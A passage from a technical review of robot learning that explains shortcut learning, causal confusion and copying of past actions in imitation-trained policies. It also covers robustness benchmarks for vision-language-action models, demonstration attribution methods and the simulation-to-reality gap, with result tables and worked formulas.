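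Researchers call this shortcut learning. The policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions in the training data but does not cause them. Held-out demonstrations from the same kitchen won't reveal the problem, because the bowl is beside the cup in those too.

### A brake light on the dashboard

The expert's own action can even produce the misleading cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One policy receives images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered.

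A driving policy that sees the car's brake light can predict the expert's braking very accurately from the light. But on the road, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so the car may drive towards a pedestrian without slowing down. A policy that can't see the light has less information but drives better, because its best remaining cue is the pedestrian. The first policy's error is called causal confusion, which means treating an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

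The researchers tested the idea on five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong. For each task, they trained two policies with the same network design on the same demonstrations, but gave one of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this was a small symbol drawn on the screen. Both policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When run on the tasks, the policy with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it earned less reward despite having lower held-out error.

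The researchers had planted the misleading cue in these tasks, but they also cite a more natural case from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V. Adding the car's recent path to the input reduced held-out error (measured as perplexity) from 0.989 to 0.834. But the policy with this history covered only about half the distance of the policy without it, and people had to intervene more than twice as often. It also had more collisions, although that difference is less certain because the results varied widely.

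Statistics on the recordings may not be enough to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. In a task where a car climbs a hill, the planted cue carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while one of the two real causes carried only 0.377 bits. The standard test checks which inputs are still informative once the previous state and action are known. Under this test, the cue and both real causes fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause. The test fails because the previous state and action fully determine the current state, so the current state adds no new information.

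De Haan and colleagues therefore chose the policy's inputs by letting it act. They trained one network to work with any combination of its inputs hidden, tried different combinations on the task, and favoured those that earned more reward. This identified the right inputs within tens of attempts on the hill car and the hopping robot. A second version, which relies on an expert's choice of action instead of a reward, did not work on the video games.

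The method needs either a reward or an available expert. It also needs a description of the scene in which each number represents a separate feature. Performance fell when the researchers deliberately mixed the hill car's three inputs. For the games, they had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Even 30 numbers allow about a billion combinations, so the method scores each number separately instead of testing every combination.

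### Repeating the previous action

A policy that receives several past images can often infer the expert's last action, even when no brake light is visible. Suppose a camera records 10 images a second while a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only one of about 600 images, when the light turns green. It is 99.8 per cent accurate on the recording, but a car it controlled would never move off from the light.

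In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem. They expected it wherever the expert's actions change slowly and past actions are easy to recover from the observations. They tested this by training policies for six simulated robots on pairs of consecutive observations, with velocities hidden, and measuring how accurately another network could predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. The prediction error was 3 to 38 times lower for the cloned policies than for the experts, so the clones repeated themselves more. One walking robot kept its right knee extended and fell over. Some policies cloned for the running robot HalfCheetah never started to move.

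The table shows the average reward per attempt, where higher is better.

| Simulated robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

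Adding the second observation helped on five of the six robots, so extra history does not always hurt overall performance. But it could have helped much more, since the remedy uses the same two observations and did better on every robot. That comparison is stronger evidence of copying than the gap to the expert, because the expert could also use the hidden velocities.

The remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy can keep whatever the two actions have in common, which it needs to act well. Engineers must know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue, so the method would not help with the bowl. Wen and colleagues also report no significant improvement yet when the policy's input is camera images.

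Copying past motion can go unnoticed in tests on recorded driving because the car usually continues as it began. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's public driving data. They kept the first second of each scene and used the lane map to generate other plausible destinations, such as after a turn or lane change. This produced about 9,100 scenes in which the same history could lead to different places.

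The imitation planner MTR forecasts six possible paths. In closed-loop simulation, following the most probable path took the car to its destination in 51 per cent of the original scenes but only 21 per cent of the new ones. This comparison is unfair because the planner was not given the new destination. When the researchers always chose the path that ended nearest the destination, the car arrived in 31 per cent of the new scenes. Harder manoeuvres may explain some of the remaining gap, so the benchmark does not completely isolate the effect of copying.

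Adding reinforcement learning raised the completion rate to 50 per cent, and the car almost never got stuck. But collisions rose from 16 to 22 per cent of attempts, and driving off the road rose from 9 to 27 per cent. The new planner was more likely to leave the usual path but was not safer, even though its reward penalised both collisions and driving off the road.

### High scores on nearly identical tests

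Large pretrained models have a similar problem. VLA developers often report results on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects in response to written instructions. It has four suites of ten tasks, and recent models typically succeed in well over 90 per cent of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for differences in the objects' starting positions that a person can hardly see.

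Researchers removed or changed objects and instructions that should have affected what a robot arm did. In one task, the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they took the dressing away, the arm reached for the empty spot where it usually stood. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters. In another scene, the model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

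The LIBERO-PRO benchmark tests how policies handle changes to an object's appearance, its position, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. The researchers tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which had all scored above 90 per cent on the standard tasks. Their success rates fell to or near zero in many of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts on the LIBERO-Goal suite after the objects had moved, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. When the researchers gradually moved an object away from its usual place, π0.5 also tolerated about twice as much displacement as the other two before it failed completely.

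*Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares these models with three others, including its own. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites.

| Model | Object's appearance | Object's position | Reworded instruction | Changed task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 95.8 | 0.8 | 52.8 |
| OpenVLA | 93.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| Leap-VLA | 90.0 | 9.5 | 85.7 | 20.4 | 45.1 |
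| X-VLA | 79.0 | 0.8 | 96.8 | 6.8 | – |
| π0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| MolmoAct | 76.0 | 1.5 | 85.8 | 1.5 | – |

The high scores for reworded instructions are weak evidence that the models understand language, because a policy that ignores the instruction will perform the usual task whatever the wording. Zhou, Xu and colleagues therefore attribute most of this apparent robustness to overfitting.

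The models must still be using instructions to some extent. In LIBERO-Goal, different tasks share the same scene, so a model needs the instruction to tell them apart, and π0.5 scores 98 per cent on the standard version. The instruction probably selects one of the movements the model has already learned, which would explain why the model fails on new combinations of familiar objects and actions.

### Going back to the trained task

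Leap-VLA, a model from the Chinese carmaker Leapmotor, did much better than the other five models on changed tasks but still failed in about four of every five attempts. Some of the failures show what it had learned. Told to turn the stove off, the arm turned it on in both of the failures that Yang and colleagues recorded. Told to put a wine bottle on the stove, the arm carried it to the rack, as in training, in two of six recorded failures. These are very few cases, but they differ from the recorded failure on the original bottle task, in which the bottle slipped from the gripper.

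The same team studied instructions that mention an absent object. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations moved things in essentially every attempt, because its training data contained no example in which the right response was to do nothing. The researchers made 240 such examples by pairing recordings with instructions for objects absent from the scene and labelling them "stay still". After training on these, the policy still produced movement in about 41 per cent of the video frames.

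They then trained the model to describe the scene and judge whether the instruction fitted it. All the "does not fit" examples came from the LIBERO-Goal scenes and all the "fits" examples from elsewhere, so the first version learned a new shortcut, judging by which scene it was shown. It blocked every attempt, including feasible ones. The researchers fixed this by adding feasible instructions for the same scenes and giving the judgement less weight in training. The policy then stayed still when an object was missing and succeeded in all 20 feasible attempts. This remedy needs a reliable list of the objects in each training scene, which a simulator supplies automatically but someone would have to make for real recordings.

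### Varying the background and the object separately

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts to the way developers build large robot datasets, by combining many smaller ones that each have little variety and differ greatly from the rest. Suppose one laboratory records only picking, on a white table, and another records only pushing, on a wooden table. The table then predicts the task perfectly, so a policy trained on both datasets has little need for the instruction. More recordings from the same two laboratories would not change this.

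Engineers can break the link by recording every task on every table. Five tasks and five tables make 25 combinations instead of five, and five kinds of lighting would raise that to 125. Generating the variety by computer takes less work. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a video model that gives a recorded demonstration a new background or new lighting. The model uses the outlines in the original video to preserve the motion, and keeps the views from several cameras consistent.

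Too much synthetic video can make a policy worse by diluting the real demonstrations. Finding the best mixture by trial and error would take a lot of computing time, because training one version of the π0 policy took about 50 hours on eight high-end processors. One group of researchers instead chose the proportion before training, by measuring how consistent the images' features remained as they added synthetic data. They report that the method improved success in unfamiliar conditions by more than 54 per cent. Their robot tests covered picking up a toy and folding clothes.

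Randomly changing features during training requires engineers to know which features are irrelevant to the task. Dai and colleagues note that randomly changing colours can confuse a robot that is supposed to choose objects by colour.

### Asking the demonstrator what matters

Dai and colleagues' method, CIVIL, gets this information from the person giving the demonstration. The person attaches physical markers to the relevant objects, such as the cup and the coffee machine, and explains the action in words, such as "pick up the cup". Training uses the markers and words to filter the camera images, so that the policy depends on the cup's position and not the bowl's. After training, the robot doesn't need the markers or explanations.

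In simulation and on a real arm, robots did better when a person identified the relevant features for them than when they had to find those features themselves, especially in unfamiliar versions of the tasks. They also did better in a user study that allowed the same total teaching time for both methods. The person must know which features matter and be able to mark or describe them, which is easier for a cup than for the slight resistance a hand feels as a lid begins to turn.

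### Tracing failures to individual demonstrations

Engineers don't always know which cue has misled a policy. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's successes and failures. Measuring this directly would mean removing each demonstration in turn, retraining the policy and testing it again, which would take 150 rounds of training for 150 demonstrations.

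CUPID uses influence functions, a mathematical approximation that avoids retraining. The engineers first run the policy several times and give each rollout a result R of +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action the robot took, they estimate how much more likely that action would become if training gave slightly more weight to a particular step of a demonstration. They calculate this from gradients, which describe how the network responds to small changes in its adjustable numbers. A demonstration's score is then

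score = (1/m) Σᵢ Rᵢ · (1/H) Σⱼ Σₖ a(j, k)

where m is the number of rollouts, H is the number of steps in each, and a(j, k) is the estimated effect of the demonstration's step k on the robot's action at step j of rollout i.

Suppose 10 of 25 rollouts succeed. If a demonstration's average effect, after the sums and the division by H, is 0.1 on the actions in each success and 0.4 on those in each failure, its score is (10 × 0.1 − 15 × 0.4) / 25 = −0.2. The demonstration contributed mostly to the robot's actions in failed rollouts, so the engineers remove it. If the two effects were swapped, the score would be +0.1 and they would keep it. They can rank newly collected demonstrations the same way to decide which to add.

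Agia and colleagues tested this on a real arm with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, using 25 rollouts to calculate the scores. In one task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually appeared with a white background, so the original policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if this made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts. After CUPID removed many of the demonstrations that combined a white background with a horizontal pull, the success rate rose to 84 per cent.

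In a second task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up. The researchers then changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was invisible to the cameras. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. Training on the demonstrations that CUPID selected raised success to between 84 and 88 per cent, because the arm picked the bin up more often. On a third task, tying a figure-of-eight knot, success improved by 38 per cent on average. Each of these rates comes from only 25 attempts, but the improvements on the book and bin tasks are too large to be due to chance.

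A method that favours consistent, predictable demonstrations would not have worked as well as CUPID. It kept too many of the sliding demonstrations, because picking up the bin involves more varied movements. Another method compares the situations in successful and failed rollouts. On the bookshelf task, it identified the stacked book as the cause of failure instead of the white background, and it could not be used on the bin task because there were no successes to compare. Data that CUPID had selected for small policies also improved π0, so a large pretrained model can still be affected by poor demonstrations.

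CUPID needs rollouts in which misleading cues cause failures, though it doesn't need a list of those cues. If the engineers had tested only the original bin, sliding might have worked, and they would have had no reason to remove those demonstrations. Engineers must also decide how many demonstrations to remove. In simulation, one lifting task needed only about 15 per cent of its data, while on another task removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. CUPID also can't supply a missing skill, so if every demonstrator had slid the bin, it would have had no better demonstrations to keep.

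## How well do large robot models cope with changed conditions?

A policy that has learned the right task may still fail when a camera moves or a sensor gives wrong readings. Researchers test for this by running the same simulated task with and without a single change, so they can trace a difference in success to that change. In these tests, vision-language-action models (VLAs) that nearly always succeed under normal conditions often fail after a modest disturbance.

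### Disturbing one part of the control loop

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs) under 22 disturbances on 40 household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times at each of three strengths per disturbance, making 93,800 rollouts in total, including the undisturbed ones. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of undisturbed rollouts but only 40 to 63 per cent of disturbed ones.

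The table shows how much of its normal success the average model kept when the researchers disturbed each part of the control loop.

| Part of the loop | Disturbances | Success kept |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Extra objects, changes in objects' weight and friction | 74% |
| Commands to the arm | Random errors, delays, dropped commands | 61% |
| Instruction | Rewording, missing details, irrelevant clauses, typing errors | 56% |
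| Camera images | Ten kinds, including blur, shadows, covered areas and a moved camera | 55% |
| Joint and gripper readings | Random errors, missing readings | 54% |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of mild disturbances. Compressing the images to JPEG quality 90, a change most people would not notice, cut the success rate of the model π0.5 from 97 to 74.5 per cent. Placing one irrelevant object on the table cut it to 75.5 per cent, but placing five cut it only to 93 per cent. Extra clutter should not help, so part of the loss may come from how the disturbed tests were run. Comparisons between disturbances are more trustworthy than the size of the overall drop.

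### Covered cameras, wrong positions and late commands

Covering part of the camera image reduced success the most. The average model kept 33 per cent of its normal success rate, compared with 39 per cent when the reported gripper position was wrong and 48 per cent when commands arrived late. Motion blur reduced success about as much as late commands on average, but its effect varied much more between models. The experiment did not isolate the causes, though the way the policies work suggests some explanations.

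The patches covered 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the image. Blur leaves a rough outline of a cup, but a patch can hide the cup completely. Most current policies use only the latest one or two images, so they have no record of where the cup was before something blocked the view.

The errors in gripper position had a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 centimetres, with errors in the angle as well. If a policy receives a position 5 centimetres too far to the left, it may move the gripper 5 centimetres too far to the right and miss the cup. For some models, a wrong reading was much worse than none. With the largest position errors, π0.5 succeeded in 31 per cent of rollouts, but when the researchers replaced all its joint and gripper readings with zeros, it succeeded in 70.5 per cent. It can evidently work from the cameras alone, but it still uses false readings when it receives them.

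When there is a delay, the policy plans from an image taken before the arm has finished its earlier commands. If each command moves the gripper 1 centimetre and five are still waiting, the gripper first moves those 5 centimetres, then the full distance to the cup shown in the image, and so overshoots the cup by 5 centimetres. All seven models did worse as the delay grew from one step to five, and π0.5's success rate fell from 72.5 to 35 per cent.

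Dropped commands did less harm than delayed ones in every model, although the researchers dropped up to a fifth of all commands. After a dropped command, the arm has moved less than planned, but the next image shows its true position and the policy can correct for the shortfall.

### Similar scores, different weaknesses

Two of the seven models, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, succeeded in 95 per cent of undisturbed rollouts. When Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the instruction, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 63 per cent and AVA-VLA in 1.5 per cent. GR00T-N1.7 did worse than AVA-VLA when the instruction left out details.

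The next table gives success rates for four models under the strongest version of each disturbance.

| Model | Undisturbed | Motion blur | No joint or gripper readings | Irrelevant clauses | 40% of image covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 71.0% | 21.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 64.5% | 0.5% | 60.5% | 19.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 61.5% | 20.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 2.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

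π0.5 had the best average over all the disturbances, but it would be a poor choice for a robot whose camera shakes. TBD-VLA would suit that robot much better, as long as its joint sensors never fail. An engineer could not learn either fact from the undisturbed scores, which differ by only 1.5 points.

### From 16 to 86 per cent on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expands the same household tasks into a larger test with 10,030 variants. Each variant changes one of seven things: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of objects. OpenVLA succeeded in 15.6 per cent of the variants and its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, in 69.6 per cent.

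A camera on the robot's wrist accounts for part of that improvement, since OpenVLA-OFT scored 55.8 per cent overall without one. The wrist camera helped most in variants that moved the scene camera, which views the whole workspace. In those variants, OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4 per cent with a wrist camera and 10.4 per cent without one, while OpenVLA, which uses only a scene camera, scored 0.8 per cent. The benchmark never moves the wrist camera, which gives a steady close-up of the gripper and the object. When the researchers blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts.

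By October 2026, the highest reported total success rate was 87.8 per cent, from *ΔWAM* (2026). This model learns to predict both the robot's actions and future video of the scene. Its training gives extra weight to the parts of the video that depend on those actions. The table compares success rates in per cent.

| Changed condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8 | 56.4 | 75.4 | 60.9 |
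| Arm's starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| Instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Image quality | 15.2 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 96.4 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 85.7 | 58.4 |
| Reported total | 15.6 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 87.8 |

The ΔWAM total does not match the rates above it. As Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboSeed*, LIBERO-Plus runs each variant once and pools the results, so larger categories count for more. Weighting the seven ΔWAM rates by the number of variants in each category gives about 83 per cent. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6 per cent, almost exactly its reported total. π0.5 may therefore still be ahead.

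A model's total score can also depend heavily on how a team trains and runs it. The older model π0 scored 69.4 per cent in a rerun, compared with 53.6 per cent in the original tests, mostly because it did better when the camera's position or the arm's starting pose had changed.

Even the newest models still often fail when the camera moves. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark for robots with two arms, the best of six models succeeded in only 45.6 per cent of attempts after the camera had moved, and ΔWAM succeeded in 19.1 per cent. Moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to positions around the robot, so a cup in the middle of the picture may now be 10 centimetres to the left of where the policy learned to reach.

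### Why scores are so much lower on LIBERO-PRO

π0.5 succeeds in nearly 86 per cent of LIBERO-Plus variants, but in about 21 per cent of LIBERO-PRO attempts with moved objects and under 1 per cent with changed tasks. The two benchmarks ask for different things. Most LIBERO-Plus variants change how the scene looks or how the instruction is worded, while the right object stays in its usual place and the task stays the same. A policy that has memorised where to reach can still do well. It does need a new path when the arm starts in a different pose, but the path leads to a familiar place.

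Only the layout category, about 15 per cent of the variants, moves the objects that the robot needs, and some of its variants add extra objects instead. Fei and colleagues found that several models' success rates fell only a little when extra objects appeared but much more when the target moved.

In separate tests, models also ignored instructions, as they had in LIBERO-PRO. Success fell almost to zero when the instruction named a different object in the same scene, and on the suite of object-moving tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one.

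The same weakness appears on a physical arm. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained three models to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres. All three were nearly perfect at both tasks, but two of them, π0.5 and OTTER, failed when told to rotate the banana. The third, the researchers' own model, receives the object's location and the name of the skill through separate channels, and it could reliably apply each skill to the other object. This supports the idea that ordinary training ties a movement to the object in the demonstrations.

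### Tests on real robots

Success rates on physical robots can be far below those in simulation. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from RoboChallenge, a public platform that runs policies on real hardware under standard conditions. Over 11 tasks on one type of arm, the paper's model succeeded in 33.6 per cent of attempts, π0.5 in 12.7 per cent and π0 in 3.6 per cent. Versions of the same three models all score between 94 and 99 per cent on the standard simulated LIBERO tasks.

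Success rates for individual tasks varied widely around the average. StarVLA-α put a cup on a coaster every time, but none of the three models ever folded a dishcloth. StarVLA-α opened a drawer in 20 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for π0.5. Many failures came partway through a task. For example, StarVLA-α never fully succeeded at wiping a table, but it earned 44.5 of 100 points for partial progress.

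Laboratories find it hard to repeat such tests exactly, because the lighting, camera angle and background differ from room to room. *RoboArena* (2025) therefore lets evaluators at several institutions choose their own scenes and tasks. They run two policies on each task without knowing which is which, and judge which did better. The project combines these comparisons into a ranking. Blind judging guards against favouritism, and the variety of rooms is closer to real use. But a buyer can't learn from a ranking how often the best policy fails.

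Simulated tests ranked the three RoboChallenge models correctly but did not show how large the gaps between them were. They can also miss a weakness. π0.5 succeeds in 96.9 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus lighting variants, some of which change the light's colour. But in the ΔWAM experiments, where it controlled a real two-armed robot moving ingredients, its average progress score fell from 0.73 under normal light to 0.10 under green light. This drop is only a warning sign, because each condition was tried just three times.

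*RoboLab* (2026) presents 120 simulated tasks that copy the camera positions, background and lighting of a widely used real robot set-up, so that researchers can check whether simulated results carry over to the real robot.

Most simulated tests change one thing at a time, whereas a real kitchen may have a moved camera and poor light at once. Fei and colleagues applied disturbances to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, and its success rate fell further than the separate effects would predict. The overall LIBERO-MOR score counts each disturbance equally, but in a warehouse with a slow wireless network, delay matters more than splashes on the lens. Engineers can therefore use simulated disturbances more reliably to find what to fix than to predict how often a robot will fail.

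### Training with several cameras

More varied training data can make a model much less sensitive to the camera's position, but it does not help equally with every kind of change. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with moved cameras, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with changed starting poses.

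Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained π0.5 on pairs of images that show the same moment from two camera positions. The correct action is the same for both images, so the training penalises any difference between the two predictions. In simplified form, the quantity it minimises is

loss = ½[(a₁ − a)² + (a₂ − a)²] + λ(a₁ − a₂)²

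where a is the demonstrated action, a₁ and a₂ are the predictions from the two images, and λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper 10 millimetres. If the policy predicts 8 from one image and 12 from the other, the first part of the loss is 4. It is also 4 if the policy predicts 12 from both. At the researchers' setting, the extra penalty raises the loss to about 11 in the first case and leaves it at 4 in the second. Training therefore works hardest on errors that depend on where the camera stands.

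The researchers blanked out the wrist camera in every test so the policy could not rely on a view that never moves. The table shows success on standard LIBERO tasks and on the LIBERO-Plus camera variants.

| Training data for π0.5 | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| One camera position | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Paired images, no extra penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired images with the penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
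| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the additional viewpoints and a smaller part from the penalty. The last row shows that the two images must capture the same moment. Otherwise, the penalty pushes the policy towards the same average action in different situations.

These tests used camera positions from the same range as training. When Huang and colleagues trained on only part of that range, the penalty still helped when the camera was farther away, rotated or moved around the table beyond the positions used in training. But it made the policy worse when the camera was higher than in training and lowered success with the usual camera.

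On a real arm, three synchronised cameras recorded the demonstrations. The penalty raised success from 48 to 67 of 90 attempts from three new camera positions, but made no real difference from the training positions, where the policy succeeded 80 times without it and 79 times with it. From the new positions, the policy closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts but took headphones off a stand in only 14 of 30. Many failures happened just before contact, when a small error in the approach angle spoiled the grasp and the thin headband was unclear in the image, a lack of detail that no training method can fix. The method also can't use most existing robot recordings, because they show each moment from a single camera.

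### More robot data can hurt

Many developers train a VLA on large collections of robot recordings before they fine-tune it for a particular job. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of this earlier training on a VLA built from a strong vision-language model. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the model succeeded in 50.3 per cent of attempts after fine-tuning alone, which used a small set of task demonstrations. Training it first on Open X-Embodiment, a large mixed collection from many robots, lowered the success rate to 30.2 per cent. Training it first on data from similar robots instead raised the rate from 50.3 to 63.6 per cent, and using varied recordings of the RoboTwin tasks themselves raised it to 79.7 per cent.

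With far more task demonstrations, most of these differences disappeared. But on a simulated humanoid, all three kinds of extra robot data reduced the success rate, from 53.8 per cent to between 27.8 and 35.4 per cent. These tests measured success under ordinary conditions, not resistance to disturbances, but they are good evidence that a larger collection isn't automatically better. Its value depends on how closely its robots and tasks match the intended use.

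The same experiments suggest that a team with plenty of data could avoid one of the weaknesses in LIBERO-MOR, sensitivity to faulty joint sensors, by leaving the arm's joint readings out of the policy's input. Adding the readings raised success on RoboTwin from 50.3 to 60.8 per cent with few demonstrations, but made almost no difference with many (88.2 per cent without the readings and 88.0 with them).

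### Computing the next actions while the robot moves

Simulated tests usually ignore the time large models take to compute, because the simulation pauses until the model has finished. The fastest version of ΔWAM, which refines its video prediction in one step, takes 0.43 seconds to produce an action chunk. A version that uses four steps takes 1.57 seconds and succeeds in only 0.3 per cent more LIBERO-Plus variants, so cutting the extra steps is an easy way to reduce delay.

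In the simplest setup, the robot stops after each chunk of actions and waits for the policy to compute the next one. If a chunk lasts one second, a policy that needs 0.43 seconds to compute it leaves the arm idle 30 per cent of the time, and one that needs 1.57 seconds leaves it idle 61 per cent of the time. Waiting is harmless when nothing else is moving, but a robot can't pause while pouring water or catching a sliding box.

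The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. The arm then never stops, but the image used to compute the new chunk is 0.43 seconds old by the time the chunk is ready. At 10 actions a second, the arm has carried out four or five actions in that time. If the policy ignores them, the robot overshoots, as in the LIBERO-MOR delay tests.

The policy must therefore account for the actions the arm will complete in the meantime and plan from the position it will then be in. The new chunk must also join the old one smoothly, or the arm will jerk at every change. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 succeeded about twice as often with a delay of one step as with five, which gives a rough idea of how much lost performance could be recovered by compensating well for the delay.

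### Successful attempts with rougher movements

An attempt counts as a success even if the robot drops a bowl, picks it up again and then puts it in the right place. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (*Is Success All You Need?*, 2026) recorded such a case with π0.5 after the camera had moved. They therefore used the LIBERO-Plus variants to compare the robot's movements in successful attempts under normal and changed conditions.

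One of their measures is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk wears out the arm and can make its movements hard for people nearby to anticipate. For positions x recorded at intervals of Δt, the average jerk is the mean of

|x(t+3) − 3x(t+2) + 3x(t+1) − x(t)| / Δt³

A gripper recorded at 0, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres, with readings a tenth of a second apart, moves at a constant speed, so its jerk is zero. If the last reading is 4 centimetres instead, the jerk is 10 metres per second cubed.

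On one suite of tasks with moved cameras, π0.5 and another model, VLANeXt, had almost the same success rate, but the typical changes in their successful attempts were very different.

| Model | Success | Time taken | Average jerk | Gripper opening and closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |

The extra gripper movement probably comes from repeated attempts to grasp. Across all models and changes, conditions that lowered success more also tended to make successful movements rougher, but the correlations were moderate (about 0.4 to 0.56). On the long-task suite, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt under several changes, but its jerk rose more.

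These measures don't show directly whether a movement was dangerous, since an arm can swing smoothly into a person. Higham and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, RoboEval, that also counts collisions and slipping objects. Their own comparison also leaves out failed attempts, which may include the most dangerous movements.

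## What goes wrong when a controller trained in simulation meets a real robot?

The large models in the last section learn mainly from recordings of people steering robots, but people can't make good recordings of some movements. *SERNF* (2026), a study of robot hands, gives the example of turning a cube between the fingers, which an operator can't do reliably by remote control because of delays and the lack of touch. Engineers usually train controllers for walking, agile flight and this kind of finger work by reinforcement learning in simulation.

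Controllers are trained in simulation mainly because they need so much practice. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) notes that a complex skill typically takes weeks or months of trial and error on a real robot, which may behave chaotically in the meantime. The paper's simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a desktop computer, so eleven hours can cover more than a year of movement.

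But a simulator is only an approximation of the robot and its surroundings. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two differences. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real worlds, and the performance gap is the resulting difference in how well a policy does:

performance gap = |J(simulation) − J(reality)|

where J is the policy's expected total reward. A wrong value for the floor's friction adds to the reality gap, but it makes no difference to a drone that never lands. It may make a walking robot fall. The news reports of humanoid falls described earlier are too vague to show whether this happened, but laboratory experiments can isolate it.

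### Where simulators are wrong

Simple simulators assume that a motor produces the requested torque, or turning force, at once. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a policy in such a simulator for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The real robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. A delay in torque can cause such shaking because the policy's corrections take effect late and overshoot, and it then overcorrects in the other direction. Late corrections also overshot in the delay tests of large models.

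Late sensor readings have a similar effect. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) noticed some of their drones bobbing slowly up and down. They reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. In their experience, such delays matter more than small errors in a drone's simulated mass or motor strength.

Simulators also save computing time by modelling contact with simple points and springs, whereas real surfaces deform, stick and slip. Friction inside the joints also causes problems. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot that could walk backwards but fell whenever it walked forwards. After the researchers retrained it with a more realistic motor model, it walked forwards normally on flat ground.

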